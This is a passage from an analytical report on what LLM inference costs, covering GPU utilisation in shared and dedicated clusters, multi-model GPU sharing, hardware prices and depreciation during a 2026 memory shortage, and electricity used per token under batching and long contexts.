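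Companies that rent datacenter GPUs can leave them almost as idle. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* describes a Cast AI report on tens of thousands of clusters that companies run on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The clusters use Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines. Average GPU utilisation was 5%. Cast AI sells software that reduces this kind of waste, so it has a commercial interest in a low figure, and it measured utilisation before any such optimisation. The average also covers GPUs used for any purpose, not just language models. The report's best example was an organisation that reached 49% on its H200 GPUs and 30% on its H100s.

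*Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of detailed measurements, covering 155,410 GPUs in Alibaba's internal cluster over six months. The company's departments, 81 of them in the record, used these GPUs for training, inference and development. The paper reports two very different kinds of utilisation.

The first is allocation, the share of GPUs that jobs have reserved, whether or not they are using them. High-priority jobs reserved 68% of capacity on average, and adding low-priority jobs raised this to 93%. To make room for low-priority jobs, Alibaba pays departments a rebate for temporarily releasing reserved GPUs. Most of this spare capacity appears around midnight, and low-priority jobs use about 90% of it. When a department needs its GPUs back, the system stops the low-priority job, which takes 13 seconds on average. Many low-priority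 jobs are inference that can wait, such as testing models or generating data.

The second measure is how busy the chips' processing units are. For online inference, which serves users immediately, the median was 6%. Most of this work came from older kinds of model, especially recommendation systems. The figure for generative AI was similar, at 5%, although it filled 94% of the GPUs' memory. A separate part of the study gives a median of 26% for Alibaba's Qwen language models, so the results depend on which jobs the study counts. These percentages also do not measure utilisation as batch fill multiplied by duty cycle, because a chip can decode all day while its arithmetic units are mostly idle.

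The departments told Li and colleagues that they reserved so much mainly to cover daily peaks, failures and special events. Some unreserved GPUs were also idle, either because they were scattered in ones and twos across machines when the next job needed eight together, or because their machine had no ordinary processors left. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026), which estimates the power use of the same fleet, points out that Alibaba could not switch off as many GPUs as the low utilisation might suggest, because jobs had reserved nearly all of them.

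### Sharing a datacenter is not the same as sharing a model

Alibaba's departments share a cluster, but most reserve whole GPUs for their own services, and those GPUs sit idle when the department's users are inactive. The same happens when a company rents a dedicated GPU, which would be just as idle in the company's own building with the same users and the same model. Pooling helps only when different customers send requests to the same running copy of a model, because one customer's requests can then use capacity that another leaves idle, and requests from several customers can be processed in the same batch.

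A renter, unlike an owner, can stop paying when there is no work. *ModelLess* (2026) gives an idea of how much this could save. It replayed a week of requests to rarely used services with dedicated GPUs, and released the GPUs whenever a service had received no request for 60 seconds. The GPUs were free for 47.8% of the time, but half of all the gaps lasted about a minute or less, and each GPU would have to be brought back into use about 99 times a day. Gaps longer than an hour made up 59% of the free time, so a renter could avoid much of the cost by switching off only for those. Switching off saves money only when there are no requests at all, and a GPU running partly filled batches costs as much as before.

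Reported utilisation is higher for shared services. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with the Chinese company Ant Group to study a platform with more than 10,000 GPUs that runs open-weight models for AI agents. GPU utilisation was 74.8% during the day on weekdays and 61.4% at night.

These figures probably overstate how full the machines were. At night, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, and throughput presumably fell by a similar amount, but GPU utilisation fell by less than a fifth. The platform probably measures the share of time a GPU is active, which is the measure Patil warned about, and its GPUs were probably running much smaller batches at night. However, the GPU figures cover the whole cluster while the requests are only a sample, and the GPUs may have been doing other work. Still, the 74.8% is better evidence of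 how much of the time the GPUs were active than of how full their batches were.

The platform's night traffic would have been even lower without automation. Automated triggers started 35.8% of its tasks, and Zheng and colleagues found that these tasks were spread more evenly over the day than those started by people. But they were also smaller, so they added less to night traffic than the same number of tasks started by people would have.

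The other evidence allows a rough estimate of a large provider's utilisation. The estimate assumes that at the weekly peak the busiest instance is just full and the average instance is at 59% to 67% of its limit, as in the SMETRIC simulation. Average utilisation is then 35% to 39% if the weekly peak is 1.7 times the mean, as in the Azure chat service, or 46% to 52% if customers in many time zones reduce that ratio to 1.29. A well-run shared service might reach 35% to 50%, compared with about 15% for the office server with 430 users and well under 1% for the Mac mini. This estimate combines evidence from different services and ignores any spare capacity kept for failures, so it could easily be too high.

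### Sharing GPUs between models

Requests for different models cannot share a batch, so pooling works separately for each model. A provider with a million customers may have only a few who use a particular model.

*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how much GPU capacity rarely used models wasted at Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace. The least popular 94% of the 779 models received 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs. Per request, these models took up nearly 16 times as many GPUs as the popular ones.

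The simplest remedy is to keep several models in one GPU's memory, but few fit. An 80-gigabyte GPU can hold only two 14-billion-parameter models at 16 bits per parameter. Another option is to store the models in the server's main memory and load each one onto a GPU when a request for it arrives. In principle, tens of models can then share a GPU, but a system that switches models only between requests soon reaches a different limit.

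Suppose there are M models, that each receives λ requests per second at random times, and that a request takes T seconds on average. Then the average number of models with at least one request in progress is

E[m] = M(1 − e^(−λT))

In Alibaba's data for rarely used models, λ is 0.037 and T is about 17 seconds. Each model receives only one request every 27 seconds, but the requests take so long that just over 46 of every 100 models are active at any moment. A provider that wants to serve all 100 without a long wait needs about 46 GPUs, so each GPU can serve only slightly more than two models.

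Xiang and colleagues' system, Aegaeon, gets around this by switching models in the middle of a response. A GPU usually generates text faster than the user needs it, so it can produce some tokens for one model, set that request's KV cache aside, work on another model and return before the first user runs out of text to read. This is practical only if switching is quick, so the team cut the switching time by up to 97%, to less than a second, partly by loading the next model while the current one was still running.

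In tests with one request per model every ten seconds, Aegaeon served 70 models on 16 GPUs, or about 4.4 models per GPU. Ten of those GPUs handled decode and six handled prefill, so counting only the decode GPUs gives seven models per GPU. The speed standard was fairly loose, allowing up to 10 seconds for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later one. With stricter limits of 2 seconds for the first token and 0.02 seconds for each later one, Aegaeon no longer did better than a system that kept up to two models in each GPU's memory.

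Alibaba then used Aegaeon for 47 models in its marketplace, which cut the number of GPUs from 1,192 to 213. The larger models needed four GPUs each, so one copy of every model would have taken only 104. Most of the original 1,192 must therefore have held extra copies, presumably for peaks, failures or different regions. Much of the saving seems to have come from having the models share one reserve instead of each keeping its own, as in the pooling calculation. Average GPU utilisation rose to 48.1%, from between 13.3% and 33.9% on the instances the team measured before the change. Alibaba Cloud (2025) has since started using the core technology in its model service.

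Switching between models raises a GPU's duty cycle but does little to fill its batches, because each model's requests still form their own small batches. A rarely used model will therefore cost more per token than a popular one of the same size, even at an efficient provider. Providers may have many rarely used models. Chutes handled requests for 9,174 models over the year of data, and Nixon and colleagues found that many had long gaps between requests.

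Ordinary methods of sharing a GPU between programs are less useful. Departments rarely used them on Alibaba's internal cluster, because programs on the same chip slow each other down and a large model fills the memory by itself. Li and colleagues suggest pairing language models with older types of models that need little memory, but they say current methods cannot yet keep response times reliable.

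Sharing also works best when different models are busy at different times. *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a cluster in which every GPU is in use, so one model can get more capacity only by taking it from another. Starting a large model from scratch is too slow to handle a sudden burst of requests, so the system keeps inactive copies partly prepared. It moves GPUs to the model whose users are furthest from getting acceptable speed. In tests, the 95th-percentile response time was 12% to 79% lower than with a method that managed each model separately. But when demand for all the models rises during the same working day, moving GPUs between them only changes which users wait, and the provider still has to buy enough GPUs for the combined peak.

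## What the hardware costs to own

A machine's fixed cost, A in the cost formula, depends on its price, useful life and resale value. All three were unusually hard to predict in 2026 because a shortage of memory chips drove up the price of nearly every machine that can run a language model.

### Machines and prices in late 2026

The last column of the table is a rough guide to how much speed a single user gets for the money, because a lone request runs about as fast as the machine can read the weights.

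| Machine | Price | Memory | Bandwidth | Power rating | Bandwidth per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | $6,995 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 240 W | 39 GB/s |
| AMD mini PC | $3,800 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 320 W | 67 GB/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | $10,799 | 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 480 W | 111 GB/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | $22,299 | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 480 W | 54 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 consumer card | $4,700 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 575 W | 381 GB/s |
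| RTX Pro 6000 workstation card | $16,000 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 600 W | 112 GB/s |
| Server with eight B300 GPUs | $1.013 million over five years | 2,304 GB | 64,000 GB/s | 14 kW | 63 GB/s |

The Spark's price comes from Funk (2026), in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. Dell sells a machine with the same chip for $1,000 less, according to Clark (2026), in *Nvidia’s DGX Spark has a match from Dell, minus the markup*. The Mac prices are from TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, and their bandwidth figures are from Apple (2026). The AMD machine is a GMKtec model in Starry Hope's *Gorgon Halo Is a Strix Halo Rename* (2026), which reports real bandwidth of about 215 GB/s on these chips, below the rated 256. The RTX 5090 price is the median at the retailer Newegg in August, from Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices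 rise by up to 39%*. The server figure comes from *The Reasoning Tax* and includes power and maintenance, so the server's row looks slightly worse than it should.

The power ratings are upper limits, and everyday use draws less. The Mac rating is for the previous Mac Studio, and the AMD rating is for the power supply of a similar Minisforum machine. Both graphics cards also need a computer to run in, but this does not always add to the price. In August, Windows Central found a complete HP desktop with an RTX 5090 for $4,390, less than the price of the card alone.

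For a model that fits in 32 GB, the RTX 5090 gives a single user nearly ten times as much bandwidth per dollar as the Spark. Buyers who mainly need memory get the most from the AMD machine, at 34 GB per $1,000, followed by either Mac at about 23 GB and the Spark at 18 GB. The RTX 5090 provides only 7 GB per $1,000 and the RTX Pro 6000 only 6 GB. Mini PCs therefore suit sparse mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but read only a small part of it for each token.

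Retail buyers can also get a single datacenter-class chip in a desktop tower, Nvidia's DGX Station, which was listed online for nearly $100,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online*). If the GPU reads its memory at the chip's usual 8 terabytes per second, the tower provides about 80 GB/s of memory bandwidth per $1,000, close to the figure for the server.

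### How the memory shortage raised prices

AI datacenters buy so much memory that manufacturers have less to sell to everyone else. HP told investors in February that memory had risen in a single quarter from 15–18% of the cost of building a PC to about 35%, Tom's Hardware reports.

| Product | Launch price | Price in late 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | $3,999 | $6,995 | 75% |
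| RTX Pro 6000 | $8,565 | $16,000 | 87% |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | $4,700 | 135% |
| Mac Studio, 512 GB | $9,499 | $22,299 | 135% |

Only the Mac gained a faster chip in the meantime. The RTX Pro 6000 has the same GPU, memory and bandwidth as at launch, as INGATE's *Memory Shortage Is Driving GPU Prices* (2026) notes, but NVIDIA raised its price twice between June and August. The Spark's price first rose in February, to $4,699, which NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) attributed to memory supply. In October NVIDIA added a 64 GB version that starts at $4,999. A year earlier, $4,000 bought twice as much memory.

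Apple's prices show the effect of memory most directly. Upgrading from 96 to 512 GB cost $9.62 per added gigabyte on the 2025 Mac Studio and costs $37.26 on the current one. TechRadar, citing the market researcher IDC, reports that memory costs rose by about 350% in a year, so Apple's increase is roughly in line with the market. A Mac with 512 GB now costs slightly more than two with 256 GB, which together cost $21,598.

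Large buyers have seen smaller increases so far. NVIDIA has told its biggest customers that AI servers will in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because the 15% is only the next increase, while the table shows the total since launch. But there are good reasons to expect a difference, since memory is a smaller part of the price of a server whose chips already sell at a high margin, and large companies can negotiate. Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026) describes the same divide among computer makers. In February, Apple's buying power was still limiting its price increases, while the small manufacturer Framework had raised the price of at least one system every month since November. Apple's protection lasted only until June,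 when the price of a MacBook Pro rose from $1,699 to $1,999 within a week, Fortune (2026) reports.

The memory shortage may last for years. Tom's Hardware reports that none of the memory plants under construction will reach volume production before late 2027. It also reports that the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is one of the main memory manufacturers, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

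### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

A buyer gives up the purchase price at once and recovers part of it by selling the machine later. In between, the money is tied up and can't earn interest or pay off a loan. The annuity formula combines these into one constant yearly cost:

A = (P − S/(1 + r)ⁿ) × r/(1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here P is the purchase price, S is the resale value after n years, and r is the cost of capital, meaning the interest the buyer pays or could have earned. The first bracket is the price minus today's value of the future sale. The second factor spreads that amount over n equal payments with interest.

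For a Spark at $6,995 and a cost of capital of 8%, the formula gives:

| Yearly cost | Kept for three years | Kept for five years |
|---|---|---|
| No resale value | $2,714 | $1,752 |
| Resale at 40% of the price after three years, or 20% after five | $1,852 | $1,513 |

The resale percentages are assumptions, and they affect the annual cost about as much as the useful life does. Keeping the machine for two more years lowers that cost by 35% if it ends up worthless, but by only 18% if the owner can sell it. Dividing $6,995 by five, without interest, gives $1,399 a year, about a fifth less than the formula's $1,752. Copes's figure of $50 a month for an RTX 4090 also left out interest and resale. Interest at 8% would raise it to $58.

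### What an hour of a chip costs its owner and a renter

The usual unit for datacenter chip costs is the chip-hour, which is one chip available for one hour, whether or not it has any work. *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, uses July 2026 prices to estimate what a chip-hour costs a very large cloud company that owns its hardware. The table lists these estimates and adds each chip's bandwidth.

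| Chip | Ownership cost per hour | Bandwidth | Bandwidth for $1 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 6000 | $0.68 | 1.8 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s |
| H100 | $1.17 | 3.35 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s |
| B200 | $1.73 | 8 TB/s | 4.6 TB/s |
| GB300 | $2.31 | 8 TB/s | 3.5 TB/s |
| Rubin (VR200) | $3.61 | 19.2 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s |

A smaller owner pays only somewhat more for the same hour. The B300 server in *The Reasoning Tax* works out at $2.89 per chip-hour, against $2.26 in SemiAnalysis's estimate for a large company. Someone who buys an RTX Pro 6000 at the current $16,000 and keeps it for five years, with 8% interest and no resale, pays 46 cents an hour for the card. The rest of the computer and the electricity add to that, but the total would probably be close to the cloud company's 68 cents. So most of the small owner's disadvantage comes from idle hours and small batches rather than the price of the machine.

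Rental prices vary widely but are much higher than these ownership costs. Patil's experiment used an H100 at $6.98 an hour, six times SemiAnalysis's figure. A test in Dborin's *Chasing Cheap Tokens*, a blog post from the inference company Doubleword, implies a price of about $1.95 an hour for the same chip, although the market has changed since. The difference between cost and rent includes profit and the cost of sales and support. Smaller providers also pay more for hardware and loans than SemiAnalysis's large cloud company.

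The provider also has to recover the cost of hours when nobody rents the chip. A provider with costs of $1.17 an hour breaks even if customers rent the chip 60% of the time at $1.95 an hour, or 17% of the time at $6.98. Customers who reserve a chip for months usually pay less per hour because they take on the risk of idle hours.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Investors disagree about how long AI chips remain useful, and cloud companies' reported profits depend on the answer. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused these companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years, given how quickly new generations come out. That same year, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. At 8% interest and with no resale value, a $1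 million server costs $388,000 a year if it lasts three years and $216,000 a year if it lasts six.

Rental prices in 2026 seem to support the longer estimates. In January, Amazon raised the price of reserving H200 GPUs by 15%, although faster chips were already on the market. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*, which covers the Cast AI report on idle GPUs, describes this as a break with two decades of falling cloud prices. Resale values have probably held up too, because an RTX Pro 6000 that sold for $8,565 in early 2025 now costs $16,000 new.

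But these prices reflect a shortage, so they are a poor guide to what a chip will be worth once supply recovers. The hourly costs in the table above are a better one. A Rubin GPU costs 19 cents an hour for each terabyte per second of bandwidth. To match that, an H100 would have to cost 63 cents an hour, a little over half of its current $1.17. The gap is smaller for 16-bit arithmetic, where Rubin is about four times as fast as an H100 at about three times the hourly cost.

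An H100 that earned only 63 cents an hour would disappoint an owner who had counted on twice as much. The owner would still keep it running, because electricity for a 700-watt chip costs far less than 63 cents an hour. A chip can therefore lose half its value in four years and remain in use for six or more, so both sides of the dispute are partly right. Burry's objection is strongest against companies that spread a chip's cost evenly over its years of use, because the early years should carry more of it.

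### Why cheap bandwidth seldom decides the matter

The RTX 5090 offers about six times as much bandwidth per dollar of purchase price as the B300 server. Consumer cards use graphics memory, which manufacturers make in large volumes and place on the board around the chip. Datacenter chips use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package and cost more to make. The price of datacenter chips also covers more capacity, faster links to other chips and a large profit margin. The workstation card loses most of the consumer card's advantage because it costs 3.4 times as much as the RTX 5090 for the same bandwidth, though it has three times the memory.

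Dborin tested whether hardware with cheaper bandwidth also produces cheaper tokens. For the price of renting one H100, Doubleword could rent four RTX 4090s, the previous generation of consumer card. Both setups ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with 500 requests at once. The four cards together generated 23,600 tokens per second and the H100 generated 13,800, so tokens from the consumer cards cost about 40% less. A single request took slightly longer on the consumer cards, 2.3 seconds instead of 2.0.

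The result may not carry over to larger models. Four RTX 4090s have only about 20% more bandwidth than an H100 but produced 71% more tokens, so bandwidth can't explain most of the gain. The model is probably too small to use an H100 fully. It also fits easily on each card, so the cards never had to exchange data.

Consumer graphics cards have too little memory to be practical for the largest models. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and takes up about 493 GB even at 4 bits. It would need at least 16 RTX 5090s, which would have almost no memory left for KV caches. The cards would cost $75,000 and could draw 9 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary household socket can supply. Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each cost about $44,600 and can hold the model with plenty of room for caches.

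Splitting a model over many chips also requires fast links between them. SemiAnalysis compares a B300 server with the GB300 NVL72, a rack that links 72 chips of the same generation and costs 2% more per chip-hour. Both ran DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro on recorded sessions of coding agents. When each user received 70 tokens a second, a token from the rack cost about a quarter as much as one from the server, and the rack handled about 530 requests at once, compared with 12 for the server. At 151 tokens a second, neither system could run more than about two requests at once, and the server was a third cheaper. SemiAnalysis warns that some of its setups count only part of the chips involved, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The overall pattern is still to be expected, since fast links lower the cost per token by making large batches possible.

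Dborin suggests splitting the model between cheap cards by layer, which needs much less communication. As with the two Sparks, this does not speed up a single request, but it suits work that can wait. Dborin's post does not include a test of this.

Staff costs can outweigh any saving on the cards. If an engineer whose time costs $100 an hour spends four hours a month looking after a server, that adds $4,800 a year, which is more than the yearly cost of an RTX Pro 6000 when its price is spread over five years. A large provider can spread the same work over thousands of chips. Since 2017, NVIDIA's licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that consumer cards need, has excluded most datacenter use. This restricts companies that want to fill a server room with consumer cards, but doesn't affect home users.

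### The machine someone already owns

Many people first run a local model on a computer they bought for other work. The purchase price is then a sunk cost, so only the extra electricity and wear count, and both are small for occasional use. The M6 chip in Apple's new Mac mini reads memory at up to 170 gigabytes per second, so it could generate up to about 28 tokens a second with the 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B. For someone who already has the machine and is happy with a model of that size, A is practically zero, and low utilisation doesn't matter.

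This reasoning fails if the buyer chose a more expensive machine to run models. On a Mac Studio, going from 96 to 256 GB of memory costs $4,000. Over five years, with 8% interest and no resale value, that is about $1,000 a year, all of which should count as a cost of inference if nothing else needs the extra memory. Starry Hope warns that most small machines have soldered memory, so buyers must choose how much they need at purchase.

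The sunk-cost argument also fails once inference interferes with the owner's other work. A model that fills most of a laptop's memory slows down other programs, and an agent that runs all day may lead the owner to replace the laptop sooner or buy a second machine, which would be a new expense rather than a sunk cost.

Owners can recover a machine's resale value by selling it, so keeping it has a cost. Suppose a Spark would sell for $5,000 today and $4,000 in a year. Keeping it for that year costs its owner $1,000 in lost value and $400 in interest, whatever the original price was. An owner who uses it only for inference should compare that $1,400, plus electricity, with a year's bill from a shared service. This cost doesn't apply to a laptop that the owner needs anyway, because they wouldn't sell it.

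### Buying or paying as you go

The annuity formula assumes the future is known, but a buyer has to guess how much they will use the machine, which models they will want and what tokens will cost elsewhere.

Falling token prices make buying hardware less worthwhile. A Spark kept for five years and then sold for 20% of its purchase price costs $1,513 a year, excluding electricity. If token prices stay constant, buying it pays off when a shared service would charge at least that much a year for the same tokens. If token prices fall by 30% a year, the service's first-year bill would have to be at least $2,593, because the savings shrink in later years. Growth of 43% a year in the user's token consumption would cancel out that fall in price, provided the machine has spare capacity, as most single-user machines do.

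The owner of an old machine gets no benefit when providers' prices fall because they have bought more efficient chips. But if prices fall because a smaller model can now do the work of a larger one, the owner can download that model and gain as much as anyone else, provided the developer publishes its weights.

New models may also be too large for the hardware someone already owns. Mark Zuckerberg promoted Muse Spark Open as running well on the new Mac Studios, but TechRadar reports that the model does not fit on even the 512 GB version once the machine has set aside working memory. Meta's setup guide calls for two 512 GB machines or four with 256 GB. Someone who spent $22,299 on the largest single Mac in November 2026 therefore has to spend as much again to run one of that month's most prominent open-weight models. A customer of a shared service can select the new model and pay its price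 per token.

Owning hardware protects a company against price increases and shortages. When Amazon raised its prices in January, companies that owned H200s paid no more than before. Concern about prices and shortages also leads some companies to keep GPUs they hardly use. Debo Ray of the software company DevZero told TechNewsWorld that holding on to capacity makes sense when it is hard to get back. But a company that uses only 5% of its capacity pays a lot for this protection.

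Renting and leasing lie between the two. Stout's *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra* reports lease prices of $49 to $110 a month for a Mac Studio. A lease shortens the commitment, but the payments are still fixed.

Waiting to buy hardware could be expensive in 2026. Funk writes that in September buyers could still find a DGX Spark for close to its launch price of $3,999. By 2 October the price was $6,995, so waiting a month could have cost nearly $3,000, about as much as two years of owning the machine. The usual advice for a buyer unsure about future use would be to pay by the token for a few months and buy only if the bill is high. Waiting costs little as long as hardware gets cheaper.

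## Electricity per token on local and datacenter machines

The last term of the cost formula, e, is the cost of the energy for one more token. A machine's power in watts is the number of joules it uses each second, so dividing power by throughput gives the energy per token:

J/token = power in watts / tokens per second

Electricity bills count kilowatt-hours, and one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. The electricity for a million tokens therefore costs

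dollars per million tokens = J/token × price per kWh / 3.6

Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, measured the power of a consumer RTX 5090 while it ran the 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. With eight requests in progress, each with 8,192 tokens of input, the card drew 353 watts and generated 411 tokens a second, or 0.86 joules per token. At that rate, generating a million tokens uses about 0.24 kilowatt-hours. This electricity costs about 2.9 cents at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, which they give as the average US commercial price.

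| Workload on one RTX 5090 | Power | Energy per output token | Electricity per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, 128 requests at once | 309 W | 0.045 J | $0.0015 |
| 8,192-token prompts, 8 requests at once | 353 W | 0.86 J | $0.029 |
| 32,768-token prompts | 390 W | 4.1 J | $0.14 |

Energy per token varies 90-fold on the same card and model, while power rises by only a quarter, so almost all of the difference comes from throughput. Much of the energy in the lower two rows probably went into prefill, because the answers had at most 512 tokens and the prompts were at least 16 times as long. A figure in joules per output token is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt length.

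Knoop and Holtmann also report that running a model on these cards is 40 to 200 times cheaper than buying tokens from budget services. The local cost includes only electricity, and the lowest figures depend on handling many requests at once.

### Power drawn between requests

A machine that is switched on uses electricity even when it has no work. If it is busy for a share d of the time, the energy per token becomes

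J/token = (P_busy + P_idle × (1 − d)/d) / tokens per second

At a duty cycle of 50%, each busy second has to carry one idle second. At 2%, it has to carry 49.

One hobbyist owns a server with four GPUs from 2016 and an AMD mini PC. The server draws about 340 watts when idle and 500 at work, by the owner's estimate, while the mini PC draws about 35 and 120 watts. Running Llama 3.1 8B, the server generates 47.5 tokens a second and the mini PC generates 40.2. The table applies the formula to both machines, using the 1.7% duty cycle of the Mac mini home server as the lowest case.

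| Energy per token | Old server | Mini PC |
|---|---|---|
| Always busy | 10.5 J | 3.0 J |
| Busy 25% of the time | 32 J | 5.6 J |
| Busy 1.7% of the time | 424 J | 53 J |

At the owner's household rate of 15.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the last row comes to $18.50 per million tokens on the server and $2.30 on the mini PC. Idle power costs about $470 a year on the server and $48 on the mini PC, and is part of A, the fixed cost. An owner can avoid most of it by letting the machine sleep, and it doesn't count against inference if the computer would be on anyway.

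Datacenter GPUs also draw power while they wait. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) measured an idle H100 at 72 watts when empty and 122 watts with a program loaded, or 10% and 17% of its 700-watt rating. A B200, from the next generation, drew 182 watts when empty and 234 watts with a program loaded. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The 1/W Law*, put the H100's idle power higher, at 300 watts or 43% of its rating, but their figure is its draw with one request in progress.

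An H100 draws an extra 50 watts while any program is loaded because NVIDIA's driver keeps the chip at full clock speed. The size of the loaded model had almost no effect, since filling 64 gigabytes of the chip's memory changed its power by less than one watt. Changing one driver setting removed nearly all of the extra power, and Vadari found no slower responses on the H100 or the older A100.

Unloading the model also saves those 50 watts, but loading it again takes energy. A model with 7 billion weights took 30 seconds to load on the H100. If the chip draws 100 to 300 watts while loading, the range Vadari uses, unloading saves energy when the next request is more than one to three minutes away. The user who sends that request has to wait for the model to load.

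Shared clusters also waste energy on GPUs that have a program loaded but are doing almost nothing. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power of 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. In long-running inference services, GPUs in this state used 48% of the energy. The team also used a small cluster to replay five request records derived from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Azure, and the share ranged from 7% to 65%. The replays kept the number of GPUs fixed, so a provider that switches GPUs off at quiet times would waste less.

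### How much energy batching saves

An H100 draws about 300 watts with one request in progress and 600 watts with 128, in the measurements that Chen and colleagues use. Because power doubles, energy per token falls by only half the factor by which throughput rises.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* by Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) has the largest set of measurements, covering 46 generative models in 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. The team measured language models only after the batch had filled and counted only GPU energy. Larger batches cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. This range may not cover a single user, because the smallest batches in the paper's comparison of number formats held eight requests.

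The type of task affected energy per token as much as batch size did. On one B200, the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation, with up to 512 requests at once. When it reasoned through science problems, its answers were about eleven times as long, and the memory had room for only 128 requests at once. Energy per token roughly doubled to 0.312 joules, and a complete answer took 2,192 joules instead of 95.

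Using a newer GPU usually reduced energy per token, though by less than filling the batch did. Chung and colleagues compared H100s and B200s under the same limits on the time between tokens, and the B200s used less energy in 63 of 72 cases. The median saving was 35%. The main exceptions came under tight limits, where splitting a model across several H100s allowed larger batches than fewer B200s could run. With a 50-millisecond limit, for example, Qwen 3 30B A3B used less energy on two H100s with a batch of 128 than on one B200 with a batch of 64.

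Storing the weights in fewer bits does not always save energy either. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, 8-bit models used more energy than 16-bit ones in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%, because converting between formats takes extra work. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, the 8-bit models used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons. But on the RTX 5090, which has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, Knoop and Holtmann found that a 4-bit format saved 41% with only eight requests in progress. A small office therefore has to test the format on its own chip to know whether it saves energy.

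*TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used by whole servers with four H100s each, including processors, memory and fans. Increasing the number of requests from 32 to 1,024 cut the energy per token by a factor of two to three, with most of the saving reached before 256. This excludes any saving from the first 32 requests. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, raising the prompt length from under 2,000 tokens to between 5,000 and 10,000 roughly tripled the energy per token.

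*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares a single request with a batch of 16. The table shows the factor by which the batch reduced energy per token for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on an H200 GPU.

| Input length | Answers of 10 tokens | Answers of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.9 | 6.0 |
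| 4,096 tokens | 1.2 | 3.7 |

With 4,096 tokens of input and a ten-token answer, batching saves almost no electricity because nearly all the work is prefill. A program that sorts long documents into categories, for example, makes requests like this. For a typical chat answer or a piece of code, the right-hand column is the better guide.

These results come from simple software that lacks the optimisations of a commercial service, and this probably affected mixture-of-experts models most. With one request at a time, OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token, took nine times as much energy per token as Llama 3.2 1B. A batch of 16 cut OLMoE's energy per token by a factor of up to 12.6. By the weight-reading calculation, a small batch should help a mixture-of-experts model less than a dense one. But this software ran each expert as a separate small operation, and the batch probably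 spread that overhead over more tokens.

### Why long contexts weaken batching

The loss for short answers comes from prefill. During decode, KV caches limit the saving, because doubling the context halves the number of requests that fit in a provider's memory. The chip still reads its full memory at every step, so each step takes about as long and draws nearly as much power as before but produces half as many tokens.

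Chen and colleagues call this the 1/W law, where W is the length of the context window. They calculated it for Llama 3.1 70B at 16 bits on eight H100s from published power measurements, without running new experiments.

| Context per request | Requests that fit | Power of each GPU | Energy per token, relative to 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 256 | 593 W | 1 |
| 16K | 64 | 557 W | 3.8 |
| 64K | 16 | 435 W | 11.7 |
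| 128K | 8 | 369 W | 20 |

The paper presents the law as exact, but its figures show a somewhat smaller increase than the law predicts. When the context grows 32-fold, from 4K to 128K tokens, the energy per token grows only 20-fold, because a GPU draws less power when its batch is small. The table gives relative energy because the paper's absolute figures seem to divide the output of eight GPUs by the power of one.

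Increasing the context from 4K to 64K tokens has little effect on a lone user's energy per token. Llama 3.1 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights, and its published dimensions imply about 328 kilobytes of cache per token. For a single request, the chips therefore read 141 gigabytes per step at 4K of context and 162 at 64K. The lone user's energy per token rises by about 14%, while the provider's rises almost twelvefold, so long contexts narrow the gap between them.

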